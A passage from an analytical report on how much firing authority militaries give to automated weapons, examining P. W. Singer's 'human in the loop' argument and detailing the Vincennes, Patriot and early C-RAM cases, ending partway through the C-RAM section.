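# How much control to give machines in war, and which command roles to leave to people

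## Singer's question and the terms needed to discuss it

Armed forces use machines for many jobs that soldiers, sailors and pilots once did. Some are uncrewed vehicles, such as reconnaissance drones and the small tracked robots that bomb-disposal teams send ahead. Others are computers on ordinary ships and missile batteries that track incoming aircraft or missiles by radar and can fire at them. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists several weapons with autonomous functions that the United States and other countries have had for decades: the Phalanx gun that protects ships, the Navy's Aegis combat system, the Army's Patriot missile system and "loitering" munitions of the Harpy type, which circle over an area looking for a target. Under defined conditions, each can select and attack targets without a person firing each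 shot. Governments and commanders therefore have to decide which parts of fighting they want machines to do.

P. W. Singer raised roughly this question in 2009, when he was an analyst at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He had just published *Wired for War*, a book on military robots for which he interviewed engineers, drone pilots, generals, Iraqi insurgents and human rights workers. His essay *Tactical Generals* (2009) describes three steps by which technology changes command. First, officers have to learn to lead troops from a distance, as generals began to do when the telegraph reached the Crimean War. Then live video and data links let a general see what a drone operator sees and take over the decision to shoot, so he has to judge when to intervene. The last step, Singer thinks, may be to work out "just what command roles to leave to humans."

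A command role is one of the jobs inside a military decision: gathering information, identifying targets, planning, deciding to fire, choosing the weapon, or supervising. Singer expected the answer to differ from role to role. In his talk *Wired for War* (2009) at the Carnegie Council, he compared elevator operators, who have vanished although people once insisted that elevators would always need them, with toll collectors, who remain although machines could replace them. The comparison illustrates that a machine's ability to do a job doesn't determine whether people will let it.

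Singer is a well-connected but partial guide. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who reviewed the book for *American Scientist* (2009), praised him for spotting new problems but found him too credulous about some Pentagon claims and thought he had talked to too few critics outside the military and the robotics industry. Many of Singer's best stories also come from unnamed interviewees.

His figures also need care. The US force that invaded Iraq in 2003 had no ground robots. *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009) counts 150 there by the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. It puts the US inventory of drones in 2008 at 5,331, almost double the number of manned fighter planes. The growth was clearly very fast, but the exact numbers are uncertain. For the 12,000, the notes to *Tactical Generals* cite a newspaper article from February 2006, which is too early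 to be the source of a 2008 figure. Gusterson's review gives about 5,000 robots in Iraq by 2005, roughly twice Singer's number.

The totals also do not measure how much authority the machines had. Many of the ground robots looked for roadside bombs while a soldier steered them. The most popular drone, the Raven, weighed four pounds, and soldiers launched it by hand to see over the next hill. The Predator, which could carry missiles, numbered about 180 in 2007.

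### The decision loop and a person's place in it

Military writers divide any decision into four stages, known as the OODA loop: observe, orient, decide and act. A corporal at a checkpoint sees a car coming fast (observe), works out whether it is an attack or a frightened driver (orient), settles on a warning shot (decide) and fires it (act). The shot changes the situation, so he starts again. Singer notes that the same stages fit Eisenhower's decision to launch the D-Day invasion.

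The loop matters here because machines can complete it faster than people. Singer quotes General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, who predicted that future decision cycles would take microseconds. The quotation comes from an article about planning for offensive cyber operations, where microseconds are plausible. Singer applies it to a general planning a campaign, for which it is much weaker evidence.

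Three phrases describe how much control a person has over a machine's attacks. With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot fire until a person approves that particular attack. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme in which software searches drone imagery for targets and passes them to people who decide. With a *human on the loop*, the machine fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. For example, a Phalanx gun in its autonomous mode acts within limits that people have set beforehand, and a sailor can break off the engagement. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine selects and attacks targets and nobody can intervene. The usual example is Harpy, a munition that waits over an area for an enemy radar to switch on and then dives into it. The crew that launched it does not pick the particular radar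 and, without a link to it, cannot call it off.

The phrases "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe how people operate a weapon, so the same hardware can fit more than one of them. A Phalanx has a human in the loop when its crew must approve each engagement. Flipping a switch puts the same crew on the loop, where they can only stop the weapon from firing. A sailor who has just half a second to press the stop button is in practice out of the loop, even though the setup meets the definition of "on the loop."

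Remote control differs from autonomy, though news reports often confuse the two. Under remote control, a person steers the machine from a distance, and fires it if it has a weapon, so the machine decides nothing about force. The PackBot, a 42-pound robot that bomb-disposal teams used in Iraq, normally works this way. A soldier drives it up to the bomb, looks through its camera and takes the bomb apart with its gripper. SWORDS, the armed robot used in the same war, was also remote-controlled. Autonomy means that the machine carries out a task without a person directing each step. Singer's example is the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone. An operator clicks a mouse to make it taxi and take off, and it then flies its route by satellite navigation and lands on command.

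Global Hawk flies itself but carries no weapon, so its autonomy covers only navigation. An *autonomous weapon* is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Saying that such a weapon "decides" means only that its program launches the attack without a person's approval.

Three more terms concern errors and law. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it, as when a driver follows the navigation system past a "road closed" sign. *Distinction* is the legal duty to aim attacks only at military targets, never at civilians. *Proportionality* is the duty not to attack a military target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain.

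Distinction and proportionality require different kinds of judgment. Singer imagines a robot that, before firing, checks whether the target is a T-80 tank, whether it is inside an authorised zone, and whether friendly troops or civilians are within 200 metres. These checks can serve distinction only if the robot correctly recognises tanks and civilians, which Singer considers the hard part in a war where fighters hide among the population. They do not address proportionality, because they substitute a fixed radius for the weighing that the law requires.

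### How Singer argues that people are already leaving the loop

When Singer asked about armed autonomous robots, specialists and officers tended to change the subject or assure him that people would always stay in the loop. His reply, *In the Loop?* (2009), argues that people began to leave the loop long before there were robots, that strong pressures will push them further out, and that each exception to the rule makes the next one easier.

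The history starts with bombers. In the Second World War the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer, worked out height, speed and trajectory and released a B-17's bombs at the moment it calculated. Captain Doug Fries, a B-52 radar navigator in the 1991 Gulf War, wrote that the navigation computer "opened the bomb bay doors and dropped the weapons into the dark." Singer's premise that people left *parts* of the loop long ago therefore holds, but in these examples the machine took over only the last stage, the act, by timing the release of bombs on targets that people had picked. His examples of machines that identify targets are Aegis and Patriot, air-defence systems whose crews, he says, had a veto and were unwilling to use it.

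He then lists the five pressures. One is the general wish for more capable robots, and the other four directly affect how much a person gets to decide.

- **Saving personnel.** A robot that needs a full-time operator saves nobody's salary. The US Army's Future Combat Systems programme planned for two soldiers to supervise ten ground robots between them. The robots would still have needed permission to fire, but people find it hard to control several machines at once, and Singer expects armies to respond by letting the machines do more unaided.
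- **Cut communications.** If a robot cannot fire without a remote operator's approval, an enemy only has to jam the link. Officers told Singer that they disliked taking people out of the loop but needed a backup plan for a robot that had lost contact.
- **Speed.** Some attacks leave no time for approval. C-RAM, an automatic gun that guarded bases in Iraq, shot at incoming rockets and mortar shells for this reason. Robot makers had also built machines that locate a sniper and point a laser at him automatically, among them a version of the PackBot that used sound detection. One officer remarked to Singer that nothing technical prevented somebody from replacing the laser with a gun.
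- **The greater acceptability of firing back.** Noah Shachtman, who edited *Wired* magazine's military coverage, told Singer that people feel "differently about the counterpunch than the punch." A robot that shoots only at whoever shot first seems less alarming than one that starts the shooting. A study group in the Office of the Secretary of Defense suggested a similar concession in 2006, under which armed robots might destroy hostile weapons on their own authority but not attack suspected combatants. They could shoot at the tank, as Singer puts it, and not at the people in it.

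Singer concludes that each exception takes an army further from the absolute rule and down what he calls a slippery slope. John Tirpak, the editor of *Air Force Magazine*, explains that once robots have a record of finding the right targets, "machines will be trusted." In an interview for *Popular Science*'s *Robots at War*, Singer more bluntly called the reasons for more autonomy an "incredible array of excuses".

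Some of these claims are factual, and anybody can check them. The bombsight, the Army's two-to-ten plan and the sniper detectors existed, though for the bomber examples the essay offers little beyond Singer's word and one navigator's recollection. The Army also requested proposals in 2007 for a system capable of "fully autonomous engagement without human intervention". The four pressures are plausible claims about incentives, but armies may not act on those incentives, and they also have reasons to hold back, such as the fear of shooting their own side.

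The slippery slope is an inference, and supporting it requires evidence that one exception made the next easier to grant. A list of exceptions in order of boldness is not such evidence. There is also an obvious place to stop, between guns that shoot down mortar shells and guns that fire back at snipers. Shooting down a shell kills no one if all goes well, while firing back at a sniper kills a person, perhaps the wrong one. The case for the first exception rests on both speed and the absence of a human target, and only speed applies to the second, so an army could accept the first and refuse the second without contradicting itself. Tirpak's mechanism can also work in reverse, since a machine with a bad record should lose trust.

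The best evidence for the slope is in another of Singer's essays, *Military Robots and the Laws of War*. It reports that the Pentagon had already claimed an inherent legal right of self-defence for drones, including a right to fire first at an anti-aircraft radar that illuminates them. If that is accurate, permission to return fire had already expanded to cover firing first. Yet the same essay recommends a firm limit under which machines may use only non-lethal weapons autonomously and a human must authorise anything lethal. Singer evidently believed that people could still stop partway down the slope, which is hard to reconcile with the closing pages of *In the Loop?*, where he says that autonomous armed robots are coming because they make too much sense to the people who matter.

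### Adams's prediction

Singer ends his argument by relying on Thomas Adams, a retired Army colonel, whose view is distinct from the slippery slope argument and in some ways harder to answer. Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) appeared in the US Army War College's journal before the invasion of Iraq, so its forecast is based on technical trends and not on the robots Singer counted there. In the passages Singer quotes, Adams says that the person in the loop is becoming "a supervisor who serves in a fail-safe capacity", stepping in when the system malfunctions. He predicts that even this role will fail, because the coming weapons will be too fast, too small and too numerous, and the battle around them too complex, for people to direct. War will then have left what Adams calls "human space", the battlefield that people can take in with their own senses.

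Singer's slope depends on a series of permissions that a government can withhold, but no order can raise the limit Adams describes on human attention and reaction time. A rule could require a human supervisor for every weapon, and the supervisor might still be useless. A government could refuse to field weapons that their supervisors cannot keep up with, but Adams doubted that it would. He wrote that the technologies were taking armies to a place they might not want to go "but probably are unable to avoid." That clause is a judgment about rivalry and politics more than about machines, and he gives no separate argument for it in the quoted passages.

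### What the other side had to say

Eliot Cohen, a military historian who served in the State Department under George W. Bush, told Singer that "People will always want humans in the loop." Officials said much the same. Adams himself noted the Joint Chiefs of Staff's position that technology can equip the warrior but never replace him, according to a December 2001 *Aviation Week* article that a member of a pilots' forum, I. M. Esperto (2001), copied there. Gordon Johnson, who led work on unmanned systems at US Joint Forces Command, told the magazine of AFCEA, a military communications association, that autonomous robots would not replace humans on the battlefield. Singer quotes the same Johnson looking forward to robots that would kill anyone who fired at American troops.

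Cohen's sentence is about what people will want, and there are solid reasons to think soldiers will want to keep these decisions, although Singer mostly reads such statements as public relations. Shachtman pointed out to Singer that shooting is the military's core skill and that nobody in uniform is eager to outsource it. Officers also have a considered view of what a command decision is. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes US Marine Corps doctrine, under which a military decision is not "merely a mathematical computation" but draws on experience, education and creative ability. Singer largely agrees. In *Tactical Generals* he cites an Air Force general's point that armies have often won by means no algorithm would have predicted, and says the general is right. Herr (2015), in *Will Humans Matter in the Wars of 2030?*, looked at past operations and current technology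 and concluded that reports of man's obsolescence in war "have been exaggerated."

The position of Werner Dahm, the chief scientist of the US Air Force, fits neither camp. He told *Popular Science*, for *The Terminator Scenario*, that he feared the military would give machines large functions that only people had performed and find out too late that the machines were not up to the task. He did not fear that machines would take over. On this view, the military should examine how well a machine performs a role before giving it up, which is an easier question to answer than whether handing over one role will lead to handing over more.

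The forecasts of the time can now be partly tested. Singer emphasizes a U.S. Joint Forces Command study, "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop", which suggested that autonomous robots might be the norm on the battlefield by 2025. He dates the study to 2005, but the command's *Military Robots of the Future* (2003) shows that it was under way by August 2003, and the library of the U.S. Naval War College (2014) lists it as Report 03-10. In a monograph for the U.S. military, Deveraux (2026) still describes the employment of lethal autonomous weapons as a gap in the Pentagon's policy, which would be strange if such weapons had become normal equipment. The forecast was therefore too early, at least for the United States. Cohen was not entirely right either, because weapons such as Phalanx could already fire without approval for each shot when he spoke.

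Part of the disagreement is over what "in the loop" means. Singer told *Popular Science* that people are "in the loop" with C-RAM only in the sense that they turn it on and off, since they have no time to choose what it shoots at. The assurance that people will always be in the loop was already false in 2009 if the phrase means approving each attack, and although it is true if switching a weapon on is enough, it is then worth very little.

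### Five questions to ask of any attack

A label such as "in the loop" covers several jobs at once, and a machine may do some of them while people do the others. It is more informative to take an attack apart and ask, of each job, who or what did it:

1. Who or what *found* the target, in the sense of noticing that something was there?
2. Who or what *identified* it as an enemy, a friend or a civilian?
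3. Who or what *decided* to fire?
4. Who or what *fired*?
5. Who or what *could have stopped* the attack, with enough time, information and authority to do so?

The sniper-detecting robot shows how a small change of equipment can shift the decision to fire from a soldier to a machine. In the version with a laser, the sensors find the shooter and mark the spot. A soldier then looks, judges who is there, and decides whether to fire. If the laser is replaced with a gun set to return fire at once, the machine finds the target, decides and fires, and a person can stop it only in the moment between the incoming shot and the reply. Almost no identification takes place, because the microphones register where a shot came from and the machine treats whoever is standing there as the enemy, although it may be an allied soldier or a man defending his house.

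## Two air-defence computers that shot down friendly and civilian aircraft

Singer argues that people have lost their place in the decision to fire, and much of his evidence comes from two air-defence systems, the US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 and killed three airmen. Singer calls the Iraq shootdowns "much the same scenario" as the airliner's, because in both cases, he says, the crews would not use their veto.

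Official inquiries into these shootdowns partly support Singer's account of Patriot. They contradict his account of the Vincennes, because the ship's computer had tracked the airliner correctly and the crew made the error.

### The four modes of Aegis

Aegis links a ship's radar to its computers and missiles. The radar follows many aircraft at once, and operators in the ship's combat information centre can call up the range, height, speed and course of each. Singer lists four modes, which give the machine more and more to do:

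1. **Semi-Automatic:** people work with the system to judge when to shoot and at what.
2. **Automatic Special:** people set the priorities, such as bombers before fighters, and the computer works out how to meet them.
3. **Automatic:** the operators still receive the data, but the system works without them.
4. **Casualty:** the system does whatever it calculates will best keep the ship from being hit.

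A crew can override Aegis in any mode. According to Singer, the Vincennes was in Semi-Automatic, the mode that leaves the most to people. The public version of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) omits the section on the ship's combat-system settings, so Singer is the only source here for the mode, but the launch sequence is consistent with his account. The missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order to take the target and then pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and Captain Will Rogers turned a key. In Semi-Automatic, no missile would have left the ship if the crew had done nothing. This is a problem for Singer's argument, because the crew had to start the launch, whereas a veto is the power to stop something that would otherwise happen.

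### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

The Vincennes was in the Gulf because Iran and Iraq were attacking each other's shipping and the United States was escorting tankers. An Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, by mistake the year before. Commanders had since told captains they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. They had also warned of a possible Iranian attack over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the military.

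On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on a helicopter from the Vincennes. At 06:43 GMT the ship opened fire on the boats. Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas four minutes later, 27 minutes behind schedule, on a regular route to Dubai that passed over the fight.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, could reconstruct what followed because Aegis records its data. Engineers at a Navy laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, extracted the radar track, the transponder replies and many of the operators' button presses, but not what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their consoles. A transponder is a radio set on an aircraft that answers an electronic query with a code. Airliners and warplanes both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The table sets the recorded data beside the crew's actions, with distances in nautical miles.

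| Time (GMT) | Recorded data on the airliner | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Radar picks it up 47 miles away. It sends Mode III code 6760, as the control tower had instructed. | An operator labels the track "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:50 | 34 miles away at 6,160 feet, still sending only Mode III. | The identification supervisor sees a Mode II code and announces a possible F-14. Another operator tags the track as an F-14 on the large display. |
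| 06:51 | 29 miles away at 7,000 feet. | The ship tells the task force commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away. He agrees but orders a warning first. |
| 06:52 | 20 miles away at about 10,000 feet. | Warnings continue without an answer. Rogers holds his fire. |
| 06:53 | 16 miles away at 11,230 feet, then 14 miles away at 12,000 feet. | A petty officer begins to call out that the aircraft is descending. |
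| 06:54 | 10 miles away at 12,950 feet when the first missile leaves, and 8 miles away at 13,500 feet when it hits. | Rogers turns the key. Several operators later recall an aircraft at 7,000 to 8,000 feet. |

The crew's first wrong information about the airliner was a Mode II code received at 06:50. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner's track, but the device he used to query transponders had a separate range setting that did not follow the track as it moved. He left it set for Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. The damp air over the Gulf was carrying radio signals unusually far that morning, so the code probably came from a military aircraft parked on the airfield there. The main system never attached a Mode II code to the airliner.

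The mistake about altitude is harder to explain. The petty officer, the ship's tactical information coordinator, shouted that the aircraft was descending, although his display showed it climbing steadily. Three others in the room also believed this, perhaps only because they had heard him. One operator remembered the airliner at 7,800 feet and six miles away. In the recordings, it was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as the wreck fell towards the sea.

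Fogarty called in a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment": a man under stress who is sure that he faces an attacking F-14 may unconsciously distort new information to fit. Fogarty also suggested a simpler explanation, that the petty officer read out the range, which was falling, and he or his listeners mistook it for the altitude. There is a third possible explanation in the tapes. The airliner had briefly carried the track number 4474 before the system renumbered it. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was flying at about 380. The published findings do not connect the two speeds, and Fogarty ruled out a mix-up of numbers on the data link between ships. None of these explanations is certain, but it is much better established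 that the crew's reports differed from the computer's data and that the computer's data were correct.

### Whether the crew believed the computer

Singer writes that the "hard data" showed the aircraft was no fighter, but that the crew trusted the computer more. The hard data were in the computer. His account also runs into trouble on several details:

- He has the computer register the plane with an icon that made it look like an F-14. According to the Department of Defense report, crew members supplied that identification, and an operator put the tag on the screen. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another.
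- He has nobody on the 18-strong command crew willing to challenge the computer. In fact one officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner, to Rogers, who raised a hand to show that he had heard. The officer was challenging his shipmates, and the computer's data supported him.
- He says the ship had the authority to fire without asking more senior officers. Whatever its authority, Rogers did ask for the task force commander's agreement, and got it.

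The testimony of Commander Lustig, the captain's air-warfare adviser, fits Singer's reading even less well. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names him as the officer faulted for not checking what he told Rogers. A glance at the console in front of him would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he did not look, wrongly trusting his colleagues over the machine. He told investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" whom he knew to be reliable.

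An American military inquiry that clears an American weapon warrants caution, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the Navy's leaders had feared for weeks that the disaster would discredit Aegis. But the recordings agree with two sources outside the ship. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, detected the same transponder code and climb, and the airliner's pilot told Bandar Abbas at 06:54 that he was passing 12,000 feet. The finding also embarrassed the Pentagon, because defence officials had been describing an aircraft that flew unusually fast for an airliner and angled down towards the ship, as the Los Angeles Times' *Key Questions Remain as Iran Air Probe Nears End* shows.

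The senior officers disagreed about whether the misreading caused the shootdown. Crowe thought it probably made no difference, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack and Rogers had very little time. The aircraft had also come from a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 label it would have stayed an "unidentified assumed hostile". General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that if Rogers had relied only on the information from his computers, he "might not have engaged".

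Crist and Fogarty have the stronger argument. Rogers had already held his fire at 20 miles, against his adviser's request, because the aircraft was giving off no radar signals, so he was evidently still assessing the threat. Fogarty also called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft in the crowded Gulf is not hostile. The captain of the Sides noted the aircraft at 11,000 feet, judged that it was no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His position was easier, since the aircraft was not flying toward him and he was not in a gun battle.

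Singer is right that engineers had built the Navy's identification tools mainly for the open ocean, and Fogarty agreed that they suited the Gulf badly. The design of Aegis also made the crew's mistakes more likely. Its large screens could not show altitude as it changed, so Rogers depended on what people told him unless he turned to a smaller display, and the transponder query device was easy to misuse in the way that the identification supervisor did. The task force commander had no live data link to check the report of an F-14, and Fogarty listed confidence in Aegis among the commander's reasons for agreeing to the attack.

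### The Tornado and a classification the crew accepted

Patriot is a truck-mounted system with a radar, a control station and missile launchers. It has two modes. In semi-automatic mode the operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator stops it.

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces the second mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. An engineer at the manufacturer told him that the company had adapted Safeguard's logic, in which the computer mostly takes over once somebody approves an engagement. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for Safeguard, since almost anything it detected would have been a warhead. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly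 jets and airliners fly in the same airspace as missiles. Its automatic mode is close to all or nothing, and operators have few chances to influence an engagement.

When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to that mode against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step. Hawley says the Army became complacent after the war and kept relying on automatic mode, and that his warnings in 1992 had no effect.

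In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's role was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar. The way Patriot classified an object therefore determined whether shooting at it was part of the crew's job.

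The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March, the second of a pair. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises a British board of inquiry's explanation of its loss. Patriot's software identified hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a transponder reply. The rules for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because the programmers had based them on the many types available around the world. The Tornado met these rules as it began its descent towards the base, and the Patriot crew saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them.

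The transponder should have saved the aircraft, but the identification system failed on both sides:

- The Tornado's transponder did not answer queries in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode. The board thought that its power supply had probably failed, a fault that might not set off any warning in the cockpit. The Patriot's own Mode 4 equipment worked.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes might not have helped if the power failure had silenced the Tornado's set altogether.

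The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognised the aircraft as a friendly one with a broken transponder.

The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They fired, within their rules of engagement, and killed the aircraft's pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

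The board found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had covered generic threats rather than the ones Iraq had, and had not taught them to recognise false alarms. The Register (2004) quoted a different account of the accident, which blamed "inexperienced US troops" who relied on technology.

### The F/A-18 and an order that launched a missile

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before it fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready. This seemed to put a person back in control of firing.

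In April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at the Patriot battalion's command post, ordered "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which he either did not know or had forgotten in the rush. The first available launcher fired, and the missile killed White.

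Patriot allows a missile to be called off in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he had not done so. Hawley thought this unfair and accused the board of hindsight bias. He too was judging after the event when he called the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen", though he says he had put his concerns about automation in writing in 1992.

Singer writes that Patriot took the two aircraft for "Iraqi rockets" and that there were only a few seconds to decide. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the battery misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The F/A-18 was classified as a ballistic missile. "Rockets" is a loose word for both and obscures why Patriot could fire on them at all. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute, not just seconds. That is short, but it is as long as Rogers had for his final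 decision, and the crew had no sign that the classification might be false. The tactical director does not fit Singer's idea of people unwilling to use their veto, because he did not realise that he had ordered an attack.

### Rare enemies and many friends

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot a substantial success in Iraq. The system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably destroyed every one. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

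With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a system with a very good classifier will shoot some down. About 60 Patriot units were deployed. If each had seen every flight once, they would have had roughly 2.5 million chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. So Patriot almost never misjudged a passing aircraft in a way that led to an attack, but Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among the system's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent.

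The board wanted operators to have more control, and it blamed a largely automatic way of working that would suit a heavy missile attack better than the skies over Iraq. Requiring human approval only for shots at aircraft would not have saved White, because the software had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Under that compromise, the machine would still fire by itself at ballistic missiles, since people are too slow to make those decisions. Any rule that gives people control over only some targets therefore depends on somebody checking how the machine classified them.

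The board's public summary is limited evidence because the full report is classified and the members say they often lacked the data to pin down exact causes. They did single out Mode IV, the encrypted transponder system. It had performed badly in many training exercises before the war, and they were "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third mistake, in which a Patriot system wrongly tracked another American fighter and the fighter's pilot bombed a radar in response.

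### Two opposite mistakes

The five questions from the previous section show how different these shootdowns were.

| | Iran Air 655 | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what found the target? | The ship's radar | The battery's radar | Patriot's radar, through a false track |
| Who or what identified it? | Crew members, against the recorded data | Patriot's software, and the battery's crew accepted it | Patriot's software |
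| Who or what decided to fire? | Captain Rogers, with his superior's agreement | The battery's crew, under self-defence rules | The software, after an order that the director did not intend as an order to fire |
| Who or what fired? | The missile supervisor and Rogers | The battery's crew, according to the British board | The first available launcher, automatically |
| Who could have stopped it? | Rogers or his air-warfare adviser, by checking the altitude | The battery's crew, for about a minute and without a wider picture | The tactical director, by leaving the launchers on standby or aborting the missile |

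The entry for who fired at the Tornado is uncertain because the sources disagree. According to the Ministry of Defence summary, the crew launched the missile, but Hawley attributes both Patriot shootdowns to automatic mode. Either way, the crew had a minute in which to prevent the attack and saw no reason to.

The crew of the Vincennes overruled sound data because of a false belief. The crew that shot down the Tornado accepted a false classification, which fits the idea of automation bias that later laboratory work has tested. An instruction to trust the computer more might have saved the airliner, but it contributed to the loss of the Tornado. An instruction to trust it less would carry the opposite risk. A crew needs some way to tell a good classification from a bad one. On the Vincennes, that meant an altitude reading the captain could see, and in Kuwait it meant a link to headquarters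 and practice with false alarms.

This is also why a right to stop the machine can be of little use. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had that right and some time to use it, but lacked the necessary information and training. The tactical director could have held back the launch, but did not understand the state of his own system. The correct information was on Rogers's ship, but it did not reach him in the middle of a gun battle.

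### What the armed forces changed

Fogarty recommended that the Navy let crews show altitude on the large Aegis screens and find a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. He also wanted radio warnings to name the code an aircraft was sending, because a pilot who hears a warning to an "unidentified aircraft" may not know it is meant for him. In missile exercises, he wanted some drones to fly like airliners. Crowe added that Aegis should separate crucial information from the rest. Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, approved the recommendations as the senior officers had amended them. He also withdrew the only formal censure, a letter that Crist had issued to the air-warfare adviser.

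In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The shootdown alone does not show whether the crew misread correct data, as on the Vincennes, or accepted a wrong classification, as in Kuwait.

After the Tornado was shot down, the British mostly changed the aircraft and its procedures. The head of RAF Strike Command asked for a transponder check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. For Patriot, the Defense Science Board proposed safe return corridors for aircraft, better links between air-defence systems, and new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

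Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared its crews to supervise it, and had not accepted that watching an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one. In 2017 he still thought the Army did not fully grasp how poorly Safeguard's kind of automation suited Patriot.

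Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and wants the Pentagon to certify designs before it awards a contract. Commanders issued the standby order, for example, to add a human check to a system built with few places for one, and within weeks an officer set off a launch by following the order.

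## An automatic gun and an armed robot in Iraq, and jammed drones in Ukraine

In 2005 the US Army sent C-RAM (Counter Rocket, Artillery and Mortar) to Iraq. It is a radar-guided gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells as they fall towards a base. Like Patriot, it is an automatic air-defence weapon, but its job was easier, because Patriot had to pick a few missiles out of a sky full of friendly jets. In 2007 the Army sent SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired from a distance. Singer writes that C-RAM shoots "without human command". If so, the Army automated the decision to fire in C-RAM but left it to a soldier in SWORDS. The two did differ, but less sharply than that, judging by Army accounts of how crews worked the gun.

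### From launch to interception

According to *R2 D2 vs Mortar Rounds* (2005), insurgents in Iraq preferred to fire mortars from civilian neighbourhoods, and crews that had survived American return fire had learned how to avoid it. Some left before the launch. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's panel discussion *Defensive Fires in Afghanistan* (2021), retired Colonel David Shank, who had been the operations officer of a C-RAM task force in Iraq, recalled launch tubes left in a field with a timer from a washing machine or dryer. Shooting back would hit an empty field or people living beside it. The Army therefore wanted a weapon that would attack the incoming shells instead of the places they were fired from.

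After American commanders in Iraq made an urgent request in June 2004, engineers quickly built an automatic gun from existing parts. They put the Phalanx, the gun that protects Navy ships, on a trailer and connected it to Army radars and command computers. The radars and alarms reached Iraq in February 2005, and the first guns followed in May.

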